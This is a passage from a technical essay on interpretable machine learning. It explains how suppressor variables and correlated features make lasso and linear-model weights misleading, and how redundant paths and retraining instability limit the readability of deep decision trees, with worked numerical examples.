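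The guarantee is also less useful for automatic retraining than Lipton's remark might suggest. If someone types 70 instead of 7 for the last output in the least-squares example, the best weight rises from 2 to 15.5. The safe step sizes depend only on the inputs, so training converges as reliably as before, but to a useless model. A unique solution does make it easier to diagnose why a model changed. If a bank retrains a lasso model each month with the same settings and the weights change, the cause must be the data. With a neural network, the cause could also be a different random start.

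An auditor who has the data, the features and $\lambda$ can refit a lasso model with a unique solution and check that the weights match the ones the company reported, apart from rounding. She could also repeat the training of a neural network if the company recorded its random starting values and every other setting. But the company might have trained a thousand networks from different starting points and kept the one whose behaviour it preferred, and she would not discover this by repeating that one run.

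Optimality certificates also let an auditor check a company's claim that its model is as simple as it could be. Lin and colleagues complain that greedy methods give no way of knowing how far a tree is from the best one. With a certificate, the auditor could find out whether a tree with half as many leaves would have been as accurate on the training data. But the company still chooses which features to include and how heavily to penalise size, and a proof that training found the best model for those choices is no evidence that the choices were good.

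## Sparse linear models with correlated features

A lasso model with five nonzero weights is easy to simulate, and its training usually has a unique solution. Lipton notes that his definition of simulatability fits the common claim that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones. But people often read a model's weights to learn about the things it describes, such as houses or patients. If the features are correlated, the weights can mislead these readers even when the model's predictions are perfect.

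### A weight on an unrelated feature

Suppose one feature is the sum of a signal $s$ and a disturbance $d$, a second feature measures the disturbance alone, and the target is the signal:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad y=s.$$

The signal and the disturbance are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If each of them is always either 1 or −1, there are four equally common cases:

| $s$ | $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ |
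|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing only $x_2$ is no help in predicting $y$, because $y$ is equally often 1 and −1 for either value of $x_2$. Yet $x_1-x_2$ equals $y$ in every row. For any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the prediction error is $(1-w_1)s-(w_1+w_2)d$, so the mean squared error is

$$(1-w_1)^2+(w_1+w_2)^2.$$

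This is zero only for the weights 1 and −1. The best model therefore gives the two features weights of equal magnitude, although one of them has no relation to the target.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. There, $x_1$ might be a sensor that picks up both brain activity and the heartbeat, and $x_2$ a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

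A suppressor can have the largest weight in the model, and that weight can be positive. In another of their examples, $x_1$ averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while $x_2$ has the same average in both. The noise in the two features is negatively correlated, so adding them cancels some of it. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ twice as much weight as $x_1$. Its output has a 0.92 correlation with the class, compared with 0.83 for $x_1$ alone.

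Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that normal pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age and that the risk depends only on how far a patient is above normal. A model could then use the score

$$\text{blood pressure}-0.5\times\text{age}-100.$$

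A 40-year-old with a reading of 140 scores 20, and an 80-year-old with the same reading scores 0. If people of all ages are equally likely to be far above their normal pressure, the disease is equally common at every age. But a doctor who sees the negative weight on age might conclude that growing older protects people from the disease.

### What the lasso does to a suppressor

The lasso removes features by penalising weights, so it might seem to solve the problem. Suppose training minimises half the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights. (The formula in the first section used the whole squared error, so its $\lambda$ would be twice as large for the same result.) As long as $w_1$ is positive and $w_2$ is negative, the quantity to minimise is

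$$\tfrac12(1-w_1)^2+\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)^2+\lambda(w_1-w_2).$$

At the lowest point, both slopes are zero. The slope for $w_2$ gives $w_1+w_2=\lambda$, and substituting this into the slope for $w_1$ gives $1-w_1=2\lambda$. The weights are therefore

$$w_1=1-2\lambda,\qquad w_2=-1+3\lambda,$$

and the mean squared error is $(2\lambda)^2+\lambda^2=5\lambda^2$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Mean squared error |
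|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 |

The suppressor drops out at $\lambda=1/3$, by which point the error has risen from 0 to 0.56. A model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1. Some of the 0.56 comes from shrinking the weight of $x_1$, but the best model that uses only $x_1$, with a weight of 0.5, still has an error of 0.5. Developers usually choose $\lambda$ by testing different values on held-out data. Here they would choose a very small value and keep the suppressor.

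The lasso can also drop a feature related to the target before it drops a suppressor. Suppose the target is $s+0.2t$, where $t$ is independent of $s$ and $d$ and also has variance 1, and $t$ is added to the model as a third feature. The weight on $t$ is $0.2-\lambda$ until it reaches zero, and the other two weights are the same as before. At $\lambda=0.25$ the weights are 0.5, −0.25 and 0, so the model has dropped $t$, which affects the target, but kept the unrelated suppressor.

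Haufe and colleagues accept that sparse models make some interpretation easier, because people have fewer features to investigate. They add that a feature with a nonzero weight in a sparse model may still be a suppressor.

### Near-duplicate features

So far we have assumed that the best weights are known exactly. In practice, people estimate them from a limited sample, and correlated features make the estimates unstable. Suppose a study records each person's body weight in the morning and evening. The two measurements, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of $r=0.99$.

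If the outputs contain random errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the variances of the least-squares weights are the diagonal entries of $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$, where $X$ is the table of features from the previous section. For $n$ people and two features,

$$X^\top X=n\begin{pmatrix}1&r\\r&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(w_1)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

The last fraction is called the variance inflation factor. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimated weight and the true one, is multiplied by the square root of this factor.

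| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 22 |

At a correlation of 0.99, evening weight predicts 98% of the variation in morning weight. Researchers can use only the remaining 2% to estimate morning weight's separate effect, so they would need 50 times as many people to measure it as precisely as they could with uncorrelated features. With more than two features, $r^2$ becomes the share of a feature's variation that all the others together predict. A feature can therefore have an unstable coefficient even if no single other feature nearly duplicates it. For example, the total number of rooms in an apartment is close to the sum of the bedrooms and bathrooms plus a constant.

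Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for both measurements, the study has 100 people and $\sigma=1$. With uncorrelated features, each estimated weight would have a standard error of 0.1. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is 0.71, so estimates of 1.2 and −0.2 would not be unusual. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one of the two estimated weights is negative in nearly half of all samples. The sum of the estimated weights still has a standard error of only 0.1. Since the two measurements are nearly equal, the predictions depend mostly on this sum, and a model with one badly wrong weight can still predict well.

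### Which near-duplicate the lasso keeps

As with the duplicated column in the previous section, the lasso avoids large weights of opposite sign. Instead, it often gives one of the two features a weight of zero. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the covariances of the two measurements with the target in the sample. If both weights are positive, setting the slopes to zero gives

$$w_2=\frac{(c_2-\lambda)-r(c_1-\lambda)}{1-r^2}.$$

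The second feature therefore stays in the model only if $c_2-\lambda$ is greater than $r(c_1-\lambda)$. For $c_1=1.00$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $r=0.99$, $c_2$ has to be above 0.995. If $c_2=0.99$, the lasso gives the morning feature a weight of 0.5 and the evening feature a weight of 0. If the two covariances are swapped, the evening feature gets 0.5 and the morning feature gets 0.

In the study of 100 people, the difference between the two covariances varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.014, nearly three times the margin of 0.005. The lasso would therefore drop one of the two measurements in roughly three out of four samples. The measurements are equally important in this example, so each is equally likely to be dropped. A reader who sees only "morning weight: 0.5" could easily conclude that evening weight doesn't matter.

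Zou and Hastie (2005) describe this behaviour in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They simulated 100 observations of a target that depended strongly on one hidden quantity and weakly on another. The model had six features, three noisy copies of each quantity, with one copy in each set reversed in sign. As they changed the penalty, the lasso's weights moved erratically and did not reveal which features belonged together. They were concerned with gene activity data. A study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 patients, and genes that share a biological pathway can be highly correlated. A biologist would want to see the whole group, but the lasso tends to pick one gene from it.

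### How leaving out a feature changes a sign

When a feature drops out of a model, retraining changes the weights of the features correlated with it. In the invented flu study based on Lipton's example, leaving out age changed the weight for vaccination from −0.05 to +0.07, although the vaccine had no effect.

The size of the change follows from the data. Of the vaccinated people, 80% were older, compared with 20% of the others, a difference of 0.6. Being older raised the predicted risk by 0.20. Without age in the model, vaccination also stands in for being older, so its weight becomes

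$$-0.05+0.20\times0.6=0.07.$$

In general, leaving out a feature changes another feature's weight by the omitted feature's weight times the slope from regressing the omitted feature on the other one. The weight changes sign if this product is opposite in sign to the original weight and larger in magnitude.

Fitting the lasso to both features, with a penalty of $\lambda=0.005$ on half the squared error, gives vaccination a weight of exactly zero, and the model is 0.10 + 0.15 × older. Data from the same 2,000 people can therefore produce a negative, positive or zero weight for vaccination. The zero weight matches the vaccine's true effect, but only because the vaccinated people's extra caution was a weak predictor. If they had been much more careful, the lasso would have given the useless vaccine a negative weight.

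### Do interpretable models share the faults of post-hoc explanations?

In the April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that linear models, additive models, sparse models and decision trees share a fundamental limitation with post-hoc explanations. Researchers call these models interpretable because they are simple, but rarely say what conclusions people can draw from them. The usual interpretations assume that the features are independent. A weight of −1 could mean that a feature carries its own information about the target, or only that it cancels noise in another feature. Because the weights alone can't distinguish these cases, Haufe and colleagues conclude that trained models "cannot be univocally interpreted" without knowledge of the causal structure behind the data.

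They judge feature-scoring methods by what they call the statistical association property, which requires that a nonzero score always mean the feature is statistically associated with the target. Reading weights as scores fails this test, since the suppressor has a weight of −1 but no association with the target. LIME, the usual versions of Shapley values and several other post-hoc methods also fail it. Some post-hoc methods report the slope of the output with respect to a feature as its importance. In a linear model this slope is the feature's weight, so these methods produce the same numbers as reading the model.

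Tests that delete features don't expose the problem either. Deleting the suppressor $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so a test that measures importance by lost accuracy would rate it as important. In one sense this is correct, because the model needs $x_2$ to predict well.

The argument also matters for audits of discrimination. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the sex-specific level, so sex has a nonzero weight. In the model $x_1-x_2$, where $x_2$ now stands for sex, the output is $s$, which has no correlation with sex, so the model treats the two groups alike on average. If an auditor bans the use of sex and the developers retrain the model on the marker alone, the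 output has a correlation of 0.71 with sex, and the model no longer treats the groups alike on average.

Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data. They give plausible examples, such as blood pressure and age, but do not count how often suppressors receive large weights. The algebra proves only that the problem can occur. The problem's size depends partly on how well a feature measures the disturbance. If $x_2$ contained independent noise with a variance of 4, for example, the best weights would be 0.56 and −0.11, and a reader would be less likely to think the suppressor important.

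Their comparison with post-hoc explanations also covers only what we can learn about the world from a model. LIME may misdescribe how the original model behaves, whereas the weights 1 and −1 describe $x_1-x_2$ exactly. A scientist looking for the causes of crime needs to know whether one of the features is a suppressor, but a defence attorney checking the arithmetic of her client's risk score doesn't.

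### Holding the other features fixed

Many statisticians would reply that the weight of −1 is correct and the reader has misunderstood it. A weight describes how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. The suppressor's weight describes a real association of this kind. In the two rows of the first table where $x_1$ is 0, $y$ is 1 when $x_2$ is −1, and −1 when $x_2$ is 1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that a suppressor is independent of the target on its own but depends on it once the other feature is known. In the medical example, older people have a lower risk than younger people with the same blood pressure.

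This reply is mathematically correct, but it makes each weight harder to use. A person reading one weight in a five-feature model has to keep the other four features in mind. The comparison may also involve a change that wouldn't happen in practice. With the invented numbers, a healthy patient who ages ten years gains 5 points from higher blood pressure and loses 5 points for age, so her score stays the same. She can't tell from the negative weight for age what to expect as she gets older.

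For near-duplicates, the comparison makes sense, but the data contain little evidence about it. To find out what morning weight adds when evening weight is fixed, researchers need people with the same evening weight but different morning weights. At a correlation of 0.99, those differences are small, which is why the standard error is so large.

The reply works even less well for a lasso model. When $\lambda=0.2$, the suppressor has a weight of −0.4, but with $x_1$ fixed, an increase of 1 in $x_2$ still goes with a fall of 1 in the target. The weight correctly describes the shrunken model but understates the association in the data. The reader also can't hold fixed a feature that the lasso has dropped. If a model keeps morning weight and drops evening weight, the coefficient on morning weight covers the effects of both.

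### Converting weights to activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed converting the weights into numbers that do show which features carry the signal. They distinguish a backward model, which computes the target from the features, from a forward model, which describes how the features arise from the target. In the suppressor example, the forward model is $x_1=1\times s+d$ and $x_2=0\times s+d$. They call the coefficients of $s$, 1 and 0, the activation pattern.

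To get the pattern, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which has the features' variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. They then divide by the variance of the model's output, which is 1 here. The variances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1, so

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

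Each entry in the pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. The suppressor correctly gets 0. For a model with a single output, the weights are proportional to the pattern when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues say that features in brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated.

*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used the method to work out which brain areas had contributed to a speech decoder. Comparing the weights with the pattern can also be informative, since a feature with a weight of −1 and a pattern entry of 0 looks like a suppressor. More generally, *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that comparing forward and backward models trained on the same data can reveal more about causal structure.

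The conversion works less well for the lasso. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a standard linear classifier without a penalty as a case where the conversion completely removes the influence of suppressors. With a penalty, the product of the covariance matrix and the weights in the example is $(1-\lambda,\lambda)$ as long as $x_2$ remains in the model. The product is $(0.8, 0.2)$ at $\lambda=0.2$ and about $(0.67, 0.33)$ at $\lambda=1/3$, where the suppressor's weight reaches zero.

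This correctly describes the sparse model. Its output is now $x_1/3$, which contains the disturbance and is therefore correlated with $x_2$. A reader who looks only at the weights would think the model had nothing to do with $x_2$, while one who looks only at the pattern might think $x_2$ was related to the target. Replacing the model's output with the target in the calculation would restore the pattern (1, 0), but this would explain the task and not the model, as Gjølbye and colleagues point out about their own method.

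For each feature in a least-squares model, the covariance with the output equals the covariance with the target, so the pattern shows only what someone could learn by comparing each feature with the target separately. In the flu study, the covariance for vaccination is positive because vaccinated people caught flu at a higher rate than unvaccinated people. The pattern describes this association correctly but is no better than the weights as a guide to the vaccine's effect.

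A reader can't use the pattern to make predictions either. Using its values, 1 and 0, as weights would give the prediction $x_1$, with a mean squared error of 1, no better than always predicting 0. She needs the weights to simulate the model and the pattern to see which features vary with its output. Calculating the pattern also requires the covariances of the features, which a printed scoring system doesn't include. The pattern is therefore a post-hoc explanation, which an inherently interpretable model isn't supposed to need.

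### Keeping correlated features together

Zou and Hastie's elastic net handles near-duplicate features by adding a penalty on the squares of the weights to the lasso's penalty. Splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 leaves the sum of the absolute values at 1 but reduces the sum of the squares from 1 to 0.5. The elastic net therefore tends to share weight between similar features.

They prove a limit on how different two weights can be. If the features have mean 0 and squares that add up to 1, and the two weights have the same sign, then

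$$|w_1-w_2|\le\frac{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}{\lambda_2}\sum_i|y_i|,$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the penalty on the squares. As the correlation approaches 1, the limit approaches zero. (The proof is for the basic version of the method. The final version multiplies all the weights by $1+\lambda_2$ to undo some of the shrinkage.)

In the body-weight example with covariances of 1.00 and 0.99, the lasso's weights were 0.5 and 0. Adding half the sum of the squared weights to the penalty, which corresponds to $\lambda_2=1$, gives final weights of 0.34 and 0.32. If another sample reverses the covariances, the weights change only slightly, so one measurement no longer replaces the other in the model.

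But stable weights are not necessarily informative. Researchers would expect covariances of 1.00 and 0.99 if morning weight had a true weight of 1 and evening weight had a true weight of 0. If both had a true weight of 0.5, the elastic net would give 0.33 and 0.33. The two results are too close to tell apart in a study of 100 people. The elastic net shows that the measurements are related, but not which of them matters.

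The elastic net doesn't remove suppressors either. Zou and Hastie's limit applies only to weights of the same sign, and a suppressor that works by subtraction has the opposite sign. With $\lambda=0.1$ and the same extra penalty, the weights in the suppressor example are 0.34 and −0.12. The final rescaling multiplies both by the same number, so the suppressor stays in the model.

Keeping correlated features together also makes a model longer. In one simulation by Zou and Hastie, 15 of the 40 features affected the target, in three groups of near-duplicates. The lasso kept 11 features in a typical run and the elastic net kept 16. The elastic net's prediction error was about a quarter lower, but a person would have to do five more multiplications for each prediction.

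The lasso and the elastic net can choose different features even when correlations are moderate. Zou and Hastie applied both to prostate cancer data with eight clinical measures, no two of which had a correlation above 0.76. Each method chose five measures, and four were the same. The lasso's fifth was the amount of benign enlargement, and the elastic net's was how far the cancer had penetrated the capsule around the prostate. The elastic net had a lower test error, 0.38 against 0.50, but this is weak evidence that its choice was better, because the standard errors were 0.11 and 0.16 and the test covered only 30 patients.

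### Letting experts choose the features

An expert can sometimes solve the problem before training starts. A doctor who knows that normal blood pressure rises with age could replace the two features with a single one, blood pressure above the normal level for the patient's age. The model predicts just as well with one positive weight, and it no longer has a negative weight on age that readers could take to mean that ageing protects people. If two features are nearly identical, she could keep the one that is easier to measure or average them.

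Experts can also make a model worse by editing it if they don't recognise a suppressor. In the pneumonia case, Caruana and colleagues proposed deleting or redrawing curves that contradicted medical knowledge. If an expert similarly deleted the $x_2$ term from the model $x_1-x_2$, because $x_2$ is known to be unrelated to the target, the model would predict $x_1$ and its mean squared error would rise from 0 to 1. Retraining on $x_1$ alone would reduce the error only to 0.5.

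Anyone who gives this reply accepts much of what Haufe and colleagues claim. The doctor can interpret the weight for age because she already knows, from outside the model, how age affects blood pressure. Such knowledge may be available for a handful of clinical measures, but it is harder to get in the gene studies that motivated the elastic net. Zou and Hastie trained a classifier to distinguish two types of leukaemia, using data on 7,129 genes from 38 patients. They first kept the 1,000 genes with the strongest individual relation to the type of leukaemia, a step that would usually discard a pure suppressor. The final model used 45 genes and classified all 34 test patients correctly. To interpret its weights with confidence, a biologist would need to know how those 45 genes affect one another, which is often what researchers run such studies to find out.

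## Deep decision trees

Each test in a decision tree can be a plain sentence such as "the patient is over 60", which looks easier to read than a weight in a linear model, whose meaning depends on which other features the model contains. But the full tree of depth 20 from the section on simulatability has more than a million tests, too many for anyone to take in, although a single prediction needs only 20 of them.

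People therefore learn how a deep tree works one path at a time. A doctor can see what the tree predicts for a particular patient, but to see how its predictions depend on age in general, she would have to read every branch on which age appears.

### One feature on many branches

Suppose a tree predicts whether people in an office will be comfortable. It first tests whether the outside temperature is above 15 °C, and both branches then test whether the window is open. On warm days, an open window leads to "comfortable" and a closed one to "uncomfortable". On cold days, the predictions are reversed. "The window is open" is equally clear on both branches, but it has opposite effects on the prediction.

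Unlike an additive model, the tree has no curve showing the effect of the window. This is also a strength, since a plain additive model couldn't represent this interaction.

A node in a deep tree can have many tests above it. If the full tree of depth 20 uses 50 features, each feature appears in about 21,000 tests on average. Half of the tests are on the lowest level, each with 19 others above it. A test there for blood pressure over 150 applies only to patients with one particular series of results on those 19 tests. The test can be stated in five or six words, but describing its role in the model exactly would take 20 clauses.

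### Tests that a prediction doesn't need

A path can also include tests that make no difference to its prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, demonstrate this with the function

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(x_3\wedge x_4),$$

which is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. For instance, a bank might approve a loan if the applicant has a job and savings, or owns a home and has no other loans. A tree that tests the four features in order has seven paths:

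| Answers on the path | Prediction | Tests the prediction doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| job, savings | approve | none |
| job, no savings, home, no other loans | approve | job, savings |
| job, no savings, home, other loans | refuse | job, home |
| job, no savings, no home | refuse | job |
| no job, home, no other loans | approve | job |
| no job, home, other loans | refuse | home |
| no job, no home | refuse | none |

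The applicant in the second row is the input (1, 0, 1, 1). She goes through all four tests, but anyone who owns a home and has no other loans gets the same answer, with or without a job or savings. The values $x_3=1$ and $x_4=1$ are therefore a sufficient reason for the prediction, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. In symbols, a set of features $S$ gives a sufficient reason for the prediction on an input $v$ if

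$$f(x)=f(v)\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ that has } x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i \text{ in } S.$$

Researchers also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation if dropping any value would make it insufficient. This reason is an abductive explanation because neither $x_3=1$ nor $x_4=1$ is sufficient alone.

A path is redundant if it contains a test that its prediction doesn't need. Five of the seven paths above are redundant, and 8 of the 16 possible inputs follow one of them.

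Changing the order of the tests would shorten the path for this applicant but lengthen it for others. If the tree began with the home and the other loans, this applicant would need two tests. But an applicant with a job, savings, a home and other loans would then need four, although the job and savings are enough to qualify. This happens because the tree has to start with the same test for everyone, while applicants qualify for different reasons.

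The gap grows with the number of pairs. Suppose the function has $k$ pairs of features and is 1 if both features in any pair are 1. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0, …, 1, 0, 1, 1), a tree that tests the features in order needs all $2k$ tests, but the last two values are a sufficient reason. With ten pairs, 18 of the 20 tests on this path are unnecessary. The whole tree has $2^{k+1}-2$ tests, or 2,046 for ten pairs, because each new pair adds two tests and requires two copies of the previous tree. Ten rules with two conditions each would describe the same function.

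### Why redundancy is hard to avoid

Izza and colleagues (2022) prove that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has this problem. Their example is a function that is 1 if at least one of $m$ features is 1, such as an alarm that goes off if any of 30 smoke detectors is triggered. If the first detector tested is triggered, the output is "alarm". Otherwise, the tree must check the other 29 in the same way. Every correct tree therefore has a path with 30 tests that ends in "alarm", although the result of the last test alone is a sufficient reason for that output. In general, the path is $m$ times as long as the reason, and $m$ can be arbitrarily large.

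The theorem is weaker evidence that people find such trees hard to understand. A reader of the detector tree would soon see that one triggered detector is enough and could ignore the 29 negative answers. The tree for ten pairs is a better example of a hard-to-read tree because it spreads ten simple conditions over 2,046 tests.

Izza and colleagues also work out which trees have no redundant paths. Each path can be written as a rule whose conditions are the tests along it. A tree has no redundant paths only if removing any condition from any rule would make that rule wrong for some input. The rules also never overlap, because every input follows exactly one path. The researchers argue that a function from a real problem is very unlikely to fit such a set of rules.

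The reason is easy to see when a tree has only two possible predictions. If one side of a test is a leaf that predicts "no", the test is unnecessary for any path on the other side that also ends in "no", because both answers lead to the same prediction. This may fail if the path tests the same feature more than once. The office tree has no such unnecessary tests, since the temperature and the window matter on all four of its paths.

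The blood pressure tree in the first section also has no redundant paths. It predicts low risk for a pressure of 150 or less, and otherwise high or medium risk depending on age. But if its developer merged low and medium into "not high", the path for a 45-year-old with a pressure of 160 would become redundant, because everyone aged 60 or under would be "not high" whatever their blood pressure. Any tree with two possible predictions, two features and three leaves has a redundant path if both tests affect the prediction.

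### Measurements on learned and published trees

For the 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI, a commercial tool, built trees with at most six levels of tests. ITI, an older program, had no such limit, although it pruned its trees. The paper gives results for 30 datasets:

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
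| Possible inputs that reach a redundant path, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Possible inputs that reach a redundant path, highest | 89% | 98% |

One of the trees with a figure of 98% came from ITI and classified emails as spam or not. About three quarters of its 72 paths were redundant. The 98% figure gives equal weight to every possible combination of feature values, including combinations that no real email has, so the share of actual emails that reach a redundant path could be quite different.

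Depth alone doesn't determine how much redundancy a tree has. ITI's tree for recognising letters had a depth of 46 and 2,429 paths, but only 6% of them were redundant. Its tree for the spect dataset had a depth of 6 and 8 paths, 7 of which were redundant. A likely reason is that the first tree has 26 possible predictions, so the two sides of a test less often lead to the same one. For a given dataset, though, Izza and colleagues report that raising the depth limit for Interpretable AI usually increased the share of redundant paths.

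The 2022 paper looks more closely at individual paths in ITI's deep trees, including these:

| Dataset | Depth of tree | Tests on one path | Features in a sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| coil2000 | 12 | 10 | 2 to 4 |
| adult | 17 | 16 | 8 |
| ann-thyroid | 48 | 40 | 5 or 6 |
| fars | 60 | 42 | 10 to 14 |

These numbers overstate the redundancy somewhat, because the third column counts tests and the fourth counts features. The version of the adult dataset in the 2020 paper has only 12 features, so a path with 16 tests must test at least one of them more than once. For example, a path might test whether a person is over 30, then over 40, then over 50. Combining these tests into one age range would shorten the path without removing any features.

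Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers. Every tree had at least one redundant path, and the share of redundant paths ranged from 11% to 80%. Eight of the trees have only three leaves, and one unnecessary test in a tree that small adds little work for the reader. The redundancy is more concerning in the largest tree, which comes from a medical application and has 20 leaves and 13 redundant paths. The researchers point out that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

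Optimal trees can also have redundant paths. On a small benchmark called monk2, CART's tree had 16 paths, 10 of them redundant, while GOSDT's had 9 paths, 5 of them redundant. Across four published trees from GOSDT and its predecessor OSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. These algorithms penalise the number of leaves, but they don't directly penalise a test that is unnecessary for some of the paths below it.

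### Removing the unnecessary tests

Once a tree is trained, a program can quickly remove redundant features from a path. The method of Izza and colleagues checks the features one at a time, allowing each to take any value. The program keeps the feature if a leaf with a different prediction then becomes reachable, and drops it otherwise.

For the applicant with the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the program might start at the bottom of the path. If $x_4$ could have any value, she could reach the leaf for a home and other loans, which predicts "refuse", so the program keeps $x_4$. It also keeps $x_3$, because the bank would refuse her without a home. Changing $x_2$ to 1 would take her to the leaf for a job and savings, which also predicts "approve", so the program drops $x_2$. It can then drop $x_1$ too, because every "refuse" leaf requires either no home or other loans. This leaves $x_3=1$ and $x_4=1$.

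The time this takes is polynomial in the size of the tree. For the trees from Interpretable AI, it took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. For ITI's larger trees, the average was 0.29 seconds.

Removing any feature from the resulting reason would make it insufficient, but it may not be the only such reason, or the shortest. (Finding the shortest is much harder, as the next section explains.) In the coil2000 tree, a single path with 10 tests contained 39 such reasons. A program that prints one of them is correct, but a user may wrongly take it to be the only explanation for the prediction.

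### Can people do without the tool?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means having succinct explanations. They think trees need explaining in practice, and that the real advantage of trees is that a computer can efficiently find rigorous explanations for them.

A defender of trees could reply that a redundant path is still a correct reason. The path is longer than it has to be, but anyone who gives the same answers to its tests will get the same prediction. It is also an exact record of how the tree reached the prediction, and a person can check it without software. Under Lipton's definition, the tree is simulatable if she can do this in reasonable time, even if she could have skipped some steps.

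But people often want to know which of their circumstances determined the decision, and a redundant path can mislead them. The applicant in the third row of the loan table has a job, a home, no savings and other loans. If the bank refuses him and shows him the path, he might conclude that owning a home counted against him. The decision follows from his lack of savings and his other loans, and he could get the loan by changing either one.

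With the whole table in front of him, he could work this out himself. In a deep tree, this is much harder. Take the tree for ten pairs and the input whose last two values are both 1. At ten seconds per test, a person can follow the path in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. To confirm that the last two values are sufficient, she has to check that none of the 1,024 leaves with the opposite prediction can be reached while those values stay the same. Checking them one by one, at ten seconds each, would take nearly three hours.

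A person can work out what a deep tree predicts without help, but usually needs a program to find out which tests the prediction depended on. The program's answer is a post-hoc explanation, although it is exact, unlike LIME's. That makes it more trustworthy, but someone who has to rely on it no longer understands the tree from its structure alone.

### Trees that change after retraining

Even an accurate reading of a tree may not hold after retraining, because slightly different data can produce a very different tree. Suppose an algorithm starts with the test that misclassifies the fewest of 100 patients. A test of feature $a$ misclassifies 30 and a test of feature $b$ misclassifies 31, so the tree starts with $a$. If we remove two patients whom only $b$ misclassifies, $b$ misclassifies 29 and the tree starts with $b$ instead. Each later test then applies to a different group of patients,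 so the rest of the tree may change too.

*Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) reports that deeper trees are less stable, because finer divisions of the data are more sensitive to chance. With 1,000 patients, for example, a full tree of depth 8 has an average of about four patients per leaf, so a few unusual cases can determine the tests at the bottom of the tree.

In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) trained a decision tree on half of the data from 930 sarcoma patients, then retrained it on all the data, with a depth limit of 4 both times. The first tree had a depth of 4 and used five features, while the second had a depth of 2 and used two.

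The distance between two trees is calculated by matching their paths and adding up the differences in feature ranges and predictions. For these two trees, it was 11.21% of the theoretical maximum. That is larger than it sounds, because trees whose thresholds had moved by an average of 50% were only about 12.5% apart. But doubling the data is a large change, and a good algorithm should learn something from it. The result shows how much a tree can change when a hospital collects more records, but it doesn't show how much a tree changes when two patients are removed from the data.

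To address this, they train many trees on resampled versions of the old and new data, then choose a new tree that is both accurate and close to the old ones on average. In the sarcoma case, this gave two trees that used the same features and differed in only one threshold, a distance of 0.18%. Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable candidate instead of the most accurate one improved stability by 38% and lowered the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. The stable trees also had 22% fewer nodes, so in this study stability didn't require larger trees.

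Small trees can be fairly stable without special treatment. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests an additive model in which each feature can have its own tree with at most two levels, and fits it five times, each time on 80% of the data. For 71% of the 376 features, all five fits had exactly the same structure, though this includes features that had no tree in any fit.

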